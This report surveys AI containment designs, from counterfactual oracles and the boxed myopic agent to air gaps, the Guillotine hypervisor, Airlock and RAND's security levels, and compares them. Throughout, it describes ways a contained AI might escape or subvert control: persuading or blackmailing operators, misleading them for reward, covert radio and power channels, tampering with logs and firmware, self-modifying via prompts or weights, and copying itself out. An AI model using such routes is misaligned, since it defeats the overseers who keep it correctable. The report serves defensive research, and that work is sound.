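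The operators get a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it, which can differ from what actually happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction became public, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. A company heading for a profit of 6 that received a prediction of 6 therefore made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones, because publishing a perfect forecast of the undisturbed profit raised the actual profit 30% above it. The experiment illustrates this gap but doesn't test safety, since such a simple network could hardly try to manipulate anyone.

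This design works only for questions that an automatic system can score, and the scoring system has to resist manipulation. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the operators must be ready to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, without seeing the oracle's answer. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict that they would and would then forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

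### The boxed myopic agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, apply the idea of episodic reward to an agent that can hold a conversation and take on any task a person can judge. They start from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. A capable enough agent of this kind could earn more by seizing control of the reward than by doing the task. Cohen and colleagues designed one that they call "unambitious", because it has no reason to seek power in the outside world. Its name is BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and it works like this:

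1. An operator goes into a room that contains the agent's computer and shuts the door. No information can leave the room while the door is closed, and the computer has no outside connection.
2. The agent prints a short text on a screen. The operator types a short reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps, which make up one episode.
3. If the operator wants to leave early, they press a button. The episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every step that remains.
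4. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door locks again.

The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode ends. By then the agent can earn no more reward for that episode, so power outside the room is worth nothing to it. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a reward of at most 1, and the agent persuades the operator to end it and leave after 40. The agent can earn at most 40, whatever happens outside afterwards. If it also counted rewards from later episodes, it might accept that loss in return for something the operator could do outside.

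The agent keeps a large set of models of the world and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. It plans each episode with the most probable model. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead. The chance of this is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from the mentor, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that this chance goes to zero over time, and that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. They call this human-level intelligence because the proof doesn't depend on the task.

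### The theorem and its assumptions

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their informal argument for BoMAI's safety. The reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory, and someone could change it later. The agent might come to believe that its reward is the stored number rather than the one the operator typed. It would then have a reason to get the operator to start an outside process that alters the memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen, so it can't learn from experience which one is right.

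The design deals with this by making models that use more memory less probable from the start. A model's initial weight is proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model may use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. Memory used between episodes doesn't count, so a model can reduce ℓ by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and updating it afterwards. An agent that plans with such a model sees no use in changing the outside world during an episode.

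Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards in it do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode caused. Their theorem is that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that there is some episode after which every model the agent plans with is benign. It rests on three assumptions:

- The true world is among the agent's models, and the mentor's true way of acting is among its guesses about the mentor.
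- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the agent.

When β is small, the agent very probably stops choosing models that need more memory than a perfect one. Evidence eventually rules out inaccurate models. Under the proof's second assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would need too much memory, so only benign models are left.

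The first assumption makes the agent impossible to build as described, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues offer the design as a theoretical starting point and hope that its safety features will carry over to practical systems.

The second assumption, that modelling a room and its surroundings takes more memory than modelling the room alone, is the most open to doubt. To test it, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network that scored above the median on each of ten standard reinforcement learning tasks. Larger environments generally needed larger networks. The smallest environment, with two variables, needed 20 units, and the two largest, with 24 variables each, needed 400 and 1,600. But an environment with three variables needed only 8 units, and the two largest differed by a factor of four despite having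 the same number of variables. The test also compared different environments, whereas the assumption is about adding surroundings to the same room. Cohen and colleagues say they don't claim to settle the matter.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) also count a model's internal states as memory, because doubling the number of states has the same effect as adding one memory cell.

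The theorem gives no date by which the agent becomes unambitious. Before publication, Cohen posted an early version of the paper on the Alignment Forum under the title *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and offered prizes for criticism. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued there that a result about the limit is easier to get than it looks. A model loses probability each time it predicts wrongly, so an agent could act on a false belief only a finite number of times. Trial and error would therefore eventually make the agent safe, if no error was disastrous. Cohen replied that he had deliberately looked for a proof that didn't need dangerous behaviour along the way. Christiano still thought the theorem established something weaker than Cohen was aiming for.

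He seems to be right about that, and the published papers make only informal claims about the early episodes. They argue that the agent will quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates it, and will learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the order in which the agent learns things.

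### Whether the boxed agent would be useful

Commenters on the forum post also doubted that the agent would be much help. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, observed that it can answer only questions whose answers the operator can judge before leaving the room. For anything else, it has a reason to say whatever sounds best. He gave the example of an operator who describes their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent still gets more reward by saying no, because the operator would leave on hearing yes, which would end the reward. Cohen accepted the point and narrowed his claim to tasks that an operator can turn into a reward without leaving.

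Christiano made a similar complaint about competition. He argued that users need good answers, and that an AI whose answers only look good to a human would put them at a disadvantage against people with fewer scruples about their AI advisers. He also objected to the amount of computation, because the agent considers every possible sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With that much computing power, he thought, one might do better to simulate a person and give them a long time to think. Cohen expected practical versions to replace the exhaustive search with a less computationally demanding method, which would then need its own safety analysis.

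His main reply was that an unambitious agent can be improved by trial and error because its mistakes are not catastrophic. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators can use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the new proposal, and they become better judges each time. The 2021 paper describes two variants of this approach. In one, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers to a question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

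The other variant drops the reward. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of an event and states a probability that it will happen. The agent tries to maximise the expected logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what happens. If the operator says 80%, the score is −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. Saying 50% scores −0.69 either way. The agent therefore does well by telling operators things that improve their predictions. To keep it from trying to rig the events, Cohen and colleagues have it predict the recorded outcomes on the assumption that its actions can't affect them. Neither variant has a proof that its answers would be correct.

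### Whether the boxed agent could persuade its operator

An ordinary oracle might persuade someone to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it, and succeeded surprisingly often. Both players were human, so we can't infer from this how often an AI would succeed, but the results suggest that a guard's resolve alone is a poor safeguard.

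The boxed agent gains nothing from release, but Wei Dai objected that it would still manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. Cohen and colleagues agree that the agent might deceive the operator, but they regard this as a failure to be useful, which the operators can find and correct.

They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it received a high reward, and because it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat once it had the reward. They are not very worried, for two reasons. First, the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving, so the threat would not be credible. Second, threatening a catastrophe is probably not the most credible option the agent has.

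The first reply works only if the operator knows which of their later actions would carry out the threat and is still willing to avoid them. A successfully manipulated operator may meet neither condition. A simpler risk, which involves no threat, is that the agent has no reason to prevent harm outside, even though it has no reason to cause it. If a convincing but mistaken medical plan earns a high reward, the operator may walk out and follow it. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because benign models concern only what the agent has an incentive to bring about.

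### Non-agentic systems

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building an AI without goals. Their Scientist AI would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty as probabilities, so that the system could consider several competing explanations at once. They suggest using it to help human scientists and as a guardrail for other AIs. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

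*Oracle AI*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, records an objection that would also apply here. To answer correctly, a system has to pick out the few true beliefs from a great many false ones, and this selection is an optimisation process whose goal is to be right. A system with that goal wouldn't necessarily try to change the world, since a goal can be limited to the accuracy of an answer. But withholding tools doesn't ensure that training produces exactly that goal, which is a question about alignment.

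A non-agentic system is also easy to turn into an agent, as developers have done with language models. Someone could do the same with a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action.

### Which restrictions the agent could rewrite

Each of these designs combines mechanisms outside the agent with features of the agent itself. An agent that can modify itself mainly threatens those features.

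| Design | Restrictions outside the agent | Restrictions inside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege permissions | Checks by the kernel or a separate server | Checks in the agent's own runtime |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | A filter that passes only listed answers | Concern for one answer at a time |
| Counterfactual oracle | Hiding, scoring and shutting down | The pursuit of that reward and no other |
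| Boxed myopic agent | The room, the button and the end of the episode | Concern for the current episode only, and the preference for models that use little memory |
| Scientist AI | The absence of connected tools | The absence of goals beyond accuracy |

The filter on a low-bandwidth oracle is the clearest case of an outside restriction. It is a very small program that compares an answer with a list, and it works the same way whatever produced the answer. Even if the oracle rewrote itself completely, it could still give only 1,024 different answers. Babcock and colleagues make the same distinction for tripwires, monitors that shut an AI down if it appears to behave dangerously. An AI with full control of its hardware could remove the tripwires, so they recommend boundaries inside the containment system that keep the AI away from them.

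A short horizon can't be imposed from outside in the same way. The operators can end an episode, but whether the agent cares about the next one depends on how it chooses its actions. If a self-modification led the boxed agent to count rewards from later episodes, the door would still work, but the agent would have a reason to use the operator as its messenger. The operators can't wipe the agent between episodes, as Lampson's total isolation would require, because it learns from the record of every earlier episode. Cohen and colleagues rule out such a self-modification through their third assumption, that nobody has tampered with the computer. They note that all results in computer science assume this. But an agent that can edit its own code or weights might tamper with the computer as part of its normal operation.

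## Physical confinement and hardware isolation

Cohen and colleagues had to assume that nobody tampers with the computer that runs their agent. Hardware can make part of that assumption true. A program can't plug in a cable or reach memory that no wire connects to it, however thoroughly it rewrites itself. Designs that rely on such limits range from a computer with no network connection to purpose-built processors and guarded buildings.

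### The air gap

An air-gapped computer or network has no connection to the outside world. An agent running on one can't send an email or copy itself to a distant server, and the operator doesn't have to trust a firewall to stop it. Data gets in or out only when a person carries it, usually on a storage device.

Babcock and colleagues argued in 2016 that an air gap is not enough for testing an AGI. It reduces the number of channels but doesn't protect the test data or the test hardware. On a disconnected machine, an agent might still alter the logs that developers rely on, or leave information on the disk for the next test to find. It might also change the firmware (the built-in software of a device such as a disk drive), in which case wiping the disk would not restore the machine to its original state.

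Air gaps are also hard to maintain. Developers may add a connection to get around a technical problem, without meaning to undo the isolation. Computers give off radio signals that vary with what they compute, so an agent could in principle signal to someone nearby by adjusting its computation. Shielding against this exists but is mainly used by militaries. Babcock and colleagues add in their 2017 guidelines that the machine's power consumption could carry messages in the same way, and that someone who doesn't understand the risk might plug a device into it.

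The guidelines list a data center in a very inaccessible place among the measures that developers in a competitive race would probably refuse because adopting them would put them behind. Air gaps also prevent agents from doing much of what people use them for. The agent with the weather spreadsheet, for example, could not fetch the forecast. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining physical isolation with other kinds of protection, so that a flaw in one layer does not defeat the rest.

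### The Guillotine design

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes keeping the model's connection to the outside and controlling it with special hardware. Guillotine is a hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, designed to contain a deployed model that may study its sandbox for a way out or try to improve itself without limit.

On an ordinary server, a virtual machine and its hypervisor run on the same processor cores. Both leave traces in shared components such as caches, the small fast memories next to each core, and these traces can leak information about the hypervisor. Guillotine runs the model's software and the hypervisor on separate sets of cores, each set with its own memory and caches. No wires lead from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, so no software setting can open a path between them.

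The hypervisor cores, however, can pause a model core, read and change its memory while it is paused, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or cut its power.

The model can't operate any device directly. It has to use a port, which the hypervisor grants for one particular device, and every request goes through the same steps:

1. The model core writes the request into a region of memory that both sides can reach.
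2. This triggers an interrupt, a signal that makes a hypervisor core attend to the request. The hardware limits how often the model can do this, so it can't flood the hypervisor with signals.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it seems reasonable, operates the device.
4. It puts the result in the shared region and sends an interrupt back.

Graphics processors (GPUs) count as devices. They do most of the arithmetic in a large model, so the hypervisor has to handle a lot of traffic for the model to run. Conventional systems can save time by giving a virtual machine direct access to a device, but Guillotine forbids this because the hypervisor must monitor every exchange.

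The hypervisor also locks the model cores' memory. Like the no-execute bit, the lock controls which pages (regions of memory) the processor may execute. The model can't create new executable pages or write to existing ones. Mickens and colleagues include the lock to stop a model from adding code to improve itself. Only the hypervisor cores control the lock, so the model cores' own operating system can't lift it.

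Before anyone loads a model onto a Guillotine system, the control terminal checks cryptographically that the hardware and hypervisor are genuine. Inspectors look for added hardware as well as altered hardware, since a model might persuade a technician to install more. When the hypervisor connects to another computer, it presents a certificate that identifies it as a Guillotine system, and it refuses connections from other Guillotine systems so that their models can't improve one another. Mickens and colleagues also want laws that require dangerous models to run on such hardware, with inspections like those for nuclear treaties.

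### Six isolation levels and seven administrators

Guillotine can hold a model at any of six levels of isolation.

| Level | What happens | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports, subject to the hypervisor's checks | – |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more | A vote |
| Severed | The hypervisor closes every port but leaves the model cores on, so that it can examine them | A vote |
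| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | A vote and reconnection |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables | A vote and new cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware and the systems that support it | Impossible |

When the misbehaviour detector raises an alarm, the control console moves the model to a stricter isolation level. The software hypervisor can request a stricter level but cannot relax the level by itself. Seven administrators run the console. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five.

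These thresholds protect against a model that manipulates its administrators. If it won over four of the seven, it still could not relax its isolation, and the other three could shut it down. It would need five, and the remaining two would be too few to tighten the isolation again. The low threshold for tightening makes sense as long as a false alarm does little harm. But three votes are also enough for immolation, so three mistaken or malicious administrators could burn down a data center.

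The hypervisor cores and the console also exchange a regular signal, the heartbeat. If either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline. Cutting the line to the console would therefore shut the model down, not free it. (An ordinary cable fault would do the same, which the model's customers might not appreciate.)

### Guillotine's untested premises

Guillotine is a design that Mickens and colleagues presented at a workshop, with no working system and no measurements of its speed, cost or resistance to attack. The slowdown could be large because the hypervisor has to handle so much GPU traffic. No experiment is needed to show that separate cores remove the side channels that run through shared caches.

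The misbehaviour detector is a bigger gap. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box, yet they include it in the trusted computing base. Their suggestions for building one include following the model's internal activity to interrupt a response that passes through problematic regions, and looking for suspicious prompts and harmful outputs. Guillotine's hypervisor would let any such detector read the model's whole state without interference from the model, but the detector could still misjudge what it reads. At the standard level, a persuasive lie that the detector misses goes out through the port like any other answer.

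Like the no-execute bit, the memory lock doesn't stop an agent from changing its behaviour through notes, prompts or weights, since these changes need no new machine code. Mickens and colleagues observe that language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording. A script also gets past the lock, because the processor treats it as data for an interpreter already in memory, much as a universal Turing machine treats another machine's rules as data. A large model's weights are mostly in the GPUs' memory, which a lock on the model cores doesn't cover.

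Guillotine still has some control over these changes. A stored note or an edit to the weights on a GPU has to pass through a port, where the hypervisor can record or refuse it. The hypervisor can also pause the model cores and read text that stays in their memory. So the design prevents one kind of self-modification and makes most others visible, but the detector has to determine whether a visible change is dangerous.

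### Airlock, a working prototype

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a less radical system built from confidential virtual machines, a feature that several processor makers already offer. The processor protects the memory of such a machine from the host, including the host's operating system and hypervisor. Airlock runs the agent and its tools in one confidential virtual machine and a supervisor in another. The supervisor checks requests against the user's policy, keeps the passwords and writes the logs. The work was partly a response to an OpenAI report of agents that escaped several kinds of sandbox during training.

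The agent's virtual machine has only two channels to the outside, one for network messages and one for files, and both go to the supervisor, which runs in a separate virtual machine. The host can't read or alter what passes between the two. Even if the agent took over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel, it would still have to go through the supervisor for every connection and every stored file. In designs that run the supervisor and the agent in the same virtual machine, an agent that took over the kernel could also rewrite the policy.

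Unlike Guillotine, Airlock comes with performance measurements. On a small development board, network throughput between the agent and the supervisor was 51% to 70% lower than when both ran in one virtual machine. File-system performance fell by less than 15%. Abdollahi and colleagues expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. The figures are estimates because the board only approximates the processors that the design requires, and the researchers used an emulator to check that the system works.

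The trusted computing base includes the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine, including a complete kernel. Physical attacks and misuse of services that the policy permits are out of scope. The agent shares hardware with the rest of the computer, so it could still send signals to a malicious host by varying its demands on that hardware. Guillotine's separate cores would close some of these covert channels, but nobody has built them.

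Airlock relies on attestation, in which the hardware gives cryptographic proof of the software that a virtual machine started with. For a self-modifying agent, this proof is out of date as soon as the agent changes its own software. Abdollahi and colleagues note that attestation doesn't show that software remains uncompromised after startup, and they don't rely on the agent's honesty. The proof is more useful for the supervisor, which the agent can't rewrite. Airlock also stores evidence of the logs in an outside ledger, so any change to earlier records will show even if an attacker later takes over the supervisor.

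### Turning off the power

Guillotine's stricter levels automate what a data center's staff could do by hand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers unplugging a data center as a way for operators to prove that its chips are idle. Staff have to disconnect both the main and backup power supplies. Outsiders can check this by measuring the site's power draw, and perhaps by thermal imaging. Unplugging the whole site also stops any other important computing there, which is a reason to house AI chips separately. Staff could instead unplug only certain servers, and inspectors could confirm this with cameras or a visit.

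*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building an off-switch into AI chips. Thousands of small security blocks of varied design, spread throughout each chip, would make the switch hard to bypass. However, a faulty block could stop legitimate work. New chips also take years to design, and replacing those already in use takes longer. The scheme requires about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, or roughly three pages of text. That is far too little for a large model's weights, but it could still worry the operator of an air-gapped site because it is plenty for a message.

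Cutting the power stops a program only on the computers that lose power. Babcock and colleagues respond to commentators who find the off switch reassuring by arguing that an AGI that understands its situation may find ways to avoid being shut down. If the agent had already copied itself elsewhere or persuaded the staff to leave it running, the switch would not help. Physical shutdown therefore depends on the rest of the containment holding until someone cuts the power.

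### Security levels for AI facilities

Most published work on guarded AI facilities aims to stop people from stealing a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates AI companies' safety policies, counts protections against theft as containment measures, and says that for loss-of-control risks, containment measures include containing the model itself. It scored Anthropic's containment measures at 40%, noting that the company described those for its latest models more as general outcomes and examples than as precise requirements.

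*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out the most widely used security scale. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a facility could probably stop. The top three levels require some form of isolation.

| Level | Attackers | Isolation of the weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees | Dedicated devices, with interfaces that make copying harder | 2 |
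| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on the rate of output | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use | 8 |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some considered limits on output extremely useful, while others thought such limits would achieve nothing and severely disrupt legitimate work. RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

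Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned the top level into a preliminary set of requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main requirements are these:

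- An air gap surrounds the whole network. Links between sites carry encrypted data through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers.
- Each "weight enclave", the part of the network with direct access to the weights, occupies a single facility and runs only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers travel on encrypted storage devices.
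- Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, without windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks radio signals, special equipment keeps the power line from revealing activity inside, and no wireless device may enter.
- People enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Only staff with the highest clearance may go in unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

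The shielding and the power equipment address the two leaks through an air gap that Babcock and colleagues described. The limit on outgoing data can keep a model's weights in the building because they are so large. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit to each organisation, but at one megabit per second, for example, one terabyte of weights would take about three months to leave. Ordinary text could leave at around forty pages a second, so the limit does very little to restrict what the model tells people outside the enclave.

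That distinction matters because an agent can do damage even if its weights stay where they are. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself out as a kind of insider threat. They expect the defences against states to help with this threat, but this version has no measures specific to misaligned AI. The rule about signed software covers code, but staff also fine-tune models in the enclaves, which changes the weights. AI agents that write and run their own research experiments do so outside the enclaves, in confined environments with limited privileges. All data from outside must be screened for text and files that might manipulate a model, but reliable screening is an unsolved research problem.

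RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of a narrower kind of facility, which only runs finished models. Its design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND considers such a facility possible today with proven technologies, and recommends starting detailed designs and prototypes. The drawbacks are fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access, so RAND suggests it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would presumably also rule out an agent that rewrites its own program.

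Official standards are less advanced. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified sites, existing standards rarely require enough control of stray signals. NIST has since begun to fill the gap with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which examines threats and missing protections and was open for public comment until 25 September 2026.

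## How containment designs are classified and compared

The designs described so far range from a few rules in an operating system to a shielded building with interlocking doors. Writers on containment have sorted them by the means they use, the burden they place on developers, where the boundary lies, what evidence they yield and what is lost by using them. These schemes often lead to different judgments of the same design, mostly because they were made to answer different questions.

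### Bostrom's four capability controls

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists four ways to limit what an AI can do:

- Boxing puts the AI in an environment where it can't cause harm.
- Incentive methods give the AI strong reasons not to cause harm.
- Stunting reduces the AI's internal capabilities.
- Tripwires detect a containment failure, or an attempt to cause one, and react automatically.

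Bostrom classifies containment designs as capability controls. The EA Forum's *Capability control method* entry contrasts these with motivation selection, which tries to restrict what the AI wants.

Most of the designs in this report are boxes. The boxed myopic agent adds an incentive, since its reward ends when the door opens, and Guillotine adds a tripwire, its misbehaviour detector. The Scientist AI doesn't fit well among containment designs because its safety depends largely on having no goals, which makes it closer to motivation selection. Incentives also blur the distinction between containment and motivation selection, since ending the reward when the door opens works only on an agent with a short horizon.

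Writers also use the terms differently. The LessWrong essay *option control* separates control of an agent's environment from control of its capabilities, on the grounds that the agent's options depend on both. Boxing would then be environmental control, although Bostrom counts it as capability control.

*Superintelligence 13*, a post for a reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, objects that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only delay the danger, because someone less careful could build an unconstrained AI that overtakes the contained one. It adds that this may be too pessimistic. The objection is weaker when containment is used only for testing.

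### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues graded containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library. Medium containment noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and heavy containment severely hinders development or makes the AI much less useful. An off button within easy reach adds almost no burden, while restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy containment.

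In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought that current AI research needed only light containment, but that this would probably not be enough for an AGI with a demonstrated ability to improve itself. Most earlier proposals were for heavy containment, which they saw as a possible "gold standard" because theory might guarantee that it works against particular weaknesses. They still wanted more research on less burdensome options that developers would adopt.

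The grade depends on the agent's job as well as the mechanism. An air gap is a small burden if the agent only has to sort files already on the disk, but a large one if it has to book flights. The burden can also shrink over time. A formally verified sandbox was once heavy by almost any standard, but it may become less so if AI keeps making proofs easier to produce.

Some containment saves users work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), the coding agent Claude Code originally asked for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention the more of them they saw. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox that allows writing inside the working folder and blocks the network by default, and the number of requests fell by 84%.

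Anthropic compares its products by how much overhead the isolation adds, how much damage an agent could do and how much the user has to judge. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can usually tell what a command will do. Claude Cowork is for office workers, so it runs the agent's commands in a virtual machine and doesn't rely on the user to evaluate them. The light, medium and heavy grades leave out the work of judging commands because users do it, not developers.

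### Boundaries and evidence

Prasakis sorts sandboxes by whether the boundary is in a kernel shared with the host, in a language runtime, or around a separate kernel. gVisor falls between two of these classes because it has its own kernel but still depends on the host's. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents, chose Firecracker as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

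In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish five boundaries, which separate the agent from its users, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the surrounding environment. They assign each paper they survey to the boundary where isolation first fails. If a user's text takes control of an agent and the agent then deletes a file, the failure counts as one at the user boundary, even though the damage happened on the disk. Prasakis would classify the same case only by the barrier between the agent and the disk.

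Other classifications are more detailed. Rashidi sorted 39 papers into 17 categories by mechanism. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes each boundary by six features: what it covers, how people define it, how fine-grained it is, which layer enforces it, what it does by default and how it changes during a session. Of these, the enforcing layer matters most when an agent modifies itself, because the agent can alter some layers.

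In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) treat a sandbox as an experiment and ask what conclusions its results can support. Their five types are simulations, digital twins (virtual models linked to a real machine), security test ranges, regulatory sandboxes and environments for software agents. Their definition can include a legally supervised trial but excludes a microVM that keeps no evidence.

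Their main rule is that a claim about real use can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. For example, a complete record of the forces on a robot's gripper can't show that its grip is safe if the calibration file is missing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov reasoned similarly when they declined to rank libkrun by its number of published flaws, which was zero.

### What a design gives up

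Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify in general that a self-modifying AGI will stay safe. He concludes that any practical design has to sacrifice one of three things:

- Generality. A shield is a fixed monitor whose rules are simple enough that it always reaches a verdict. The agent loses any decision those rules can't express. Applied to self-modification, a shield would permit only a small, fixed set of changes.
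- Speed. With proof-carrying code, the agent has to supply a proof that an action is safe before taking it. A self-modifying agent would have to stop after each change and wait for a new check.
- Exactness. A tester can settle for, say, 99.9% confidence.

He says each design gives up exactly one of these, but his example of something close to industry practice gives up two. That design stops the agent after every change and recertifies it at 99.9% confidence, so it is both slower and inexact.

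He also discusses boxing and short planning horizons without saying which of the three they sacrifice, and neither fits the classification well. Boxing an oracle removes most of its influence on the world. The three sacrifices are what designers give up to predict an agent's behaviour, while boxing enforces limits on the agent and mostly reduces its usefulness.

He thinks having one AGI supervise another fails because it doesn't require the agent to give anything up. A supervisor able to check a general AI would itself have to be a general AI, and would be just as hard to certify.

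### Six requirements for a container

Babcock and colleagues also listed what a container for testing an AGI should do:

1. Prevent unintended channels, including radio interference, deleted files that remain on the disk and information left over from earlier tests.
2. Protect the integrity of logs and debugging information.
3. Support reliable checks that can shut the agent down. The agent should be unable to remove these checks or inspect them in detail.
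4. Make tests reproducible, so that a rerun with the same inputs gives the same result.
5. Allow a secure reset of the hardware after each test.
6. Isolate tests from one another, even when they run at the same time or on the same machine.

No software available in 2016 met all six. An air gap helps mainly with the first. A microVM also makes a reset easier, since the operator can discard the whole virtual machine. Timing signals may still pass between tests that share a processor, though Guillotine's separate cores would block some of them. The boxed myopic agent can't be fully reset, because it learns across episodes.

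Meeting the second and third requirements means keeping records and checks out of the agent's reach. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training system in which agents have full control inside a gVisor sandbox. Its designers trust nothing inside the sandbox. They keep the tool-call logs, network rules and reference answers outside it, because an agent could alter the tools that a check inside would use.

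Reproducibility gets less attention. It is hard to achieve when an agent reads live web pages or calls a model on a supplier's computers, because the pages or the model can change between runs. It may not be worth the trouble for an agent in everyday use, but a tester will struggle to explain a strange result that can't be repeated.

The requirements can also conflict. Anthropic found that the virtual machine used to contain Claude Cowork also kept out its customers' security software. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

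### The designs side by side

The last column of the table shows whether an agent could remove the limit by changing itself. "No" applies only if the operator has kept the mechanism out of the agent's reach, and the mechanism may still have flaws.

| Design | What it limits | What the operator must trust | Cost in usefulness | Does the limit depend on the agent's own code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
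| Language runtime | Memory and available functions | The host's kernel, the runtime and every function passed in | Many ordinary tools won't run | No |
| Operating-system restrictions | Files and system calls | The host's kernel and the rules | Low, but strict rules can break builds | No |
| Container | Visible files, programs and network | The host's kernel | Low | No |
| gVisor | The same, plus direct use of the host's kernel | gVisor and the kernel code behind 84 system calls | Slower system calls and some missing features | No |
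| MicroVM | Access to anything outside the virtual machine | The monitor, the processor and part of the host's kernel | More memory, slower starts and extra setup for sharing | No |
| Least-privilege permissions | Available tools | The checks and whoever chose the permissions | Loses tasks that need a withheld tool | Only if the checks are in the agent's runtime |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Number of possible answers | The filter, the timing of replies and the people who act on them | Only questions with a short list of answers | The number of answers: no. Coordination between answers: yes |
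| Counterfactual oracle | What the oracle gains from its answers | The systems that hide, score and shut down | Only questions that a system can score automatically | Yes |
| Boxed myopic agent | Outside contact, and reasons to seek power there | The room and an untampered computer | Only tasks the operator can judge before leaving | The room: no. The short horizon: yes |
| Scientist AI | Goals and tools | The training process and whoever connects tools | Takes no actions itself | Goals: yes. Tools: no |
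| Air gap | Network connections | Staff and shielding | No live data or online services | No |
| Guillotine | Every exchange with a device | Special hardware, the hypervisor, the detector and the administrators | Not measured | No |
| Airlock | Network messages and files | The processor, its firmware and the supervisor's virtual machine | Network throughput an estimated 51% to 70% lower | No |
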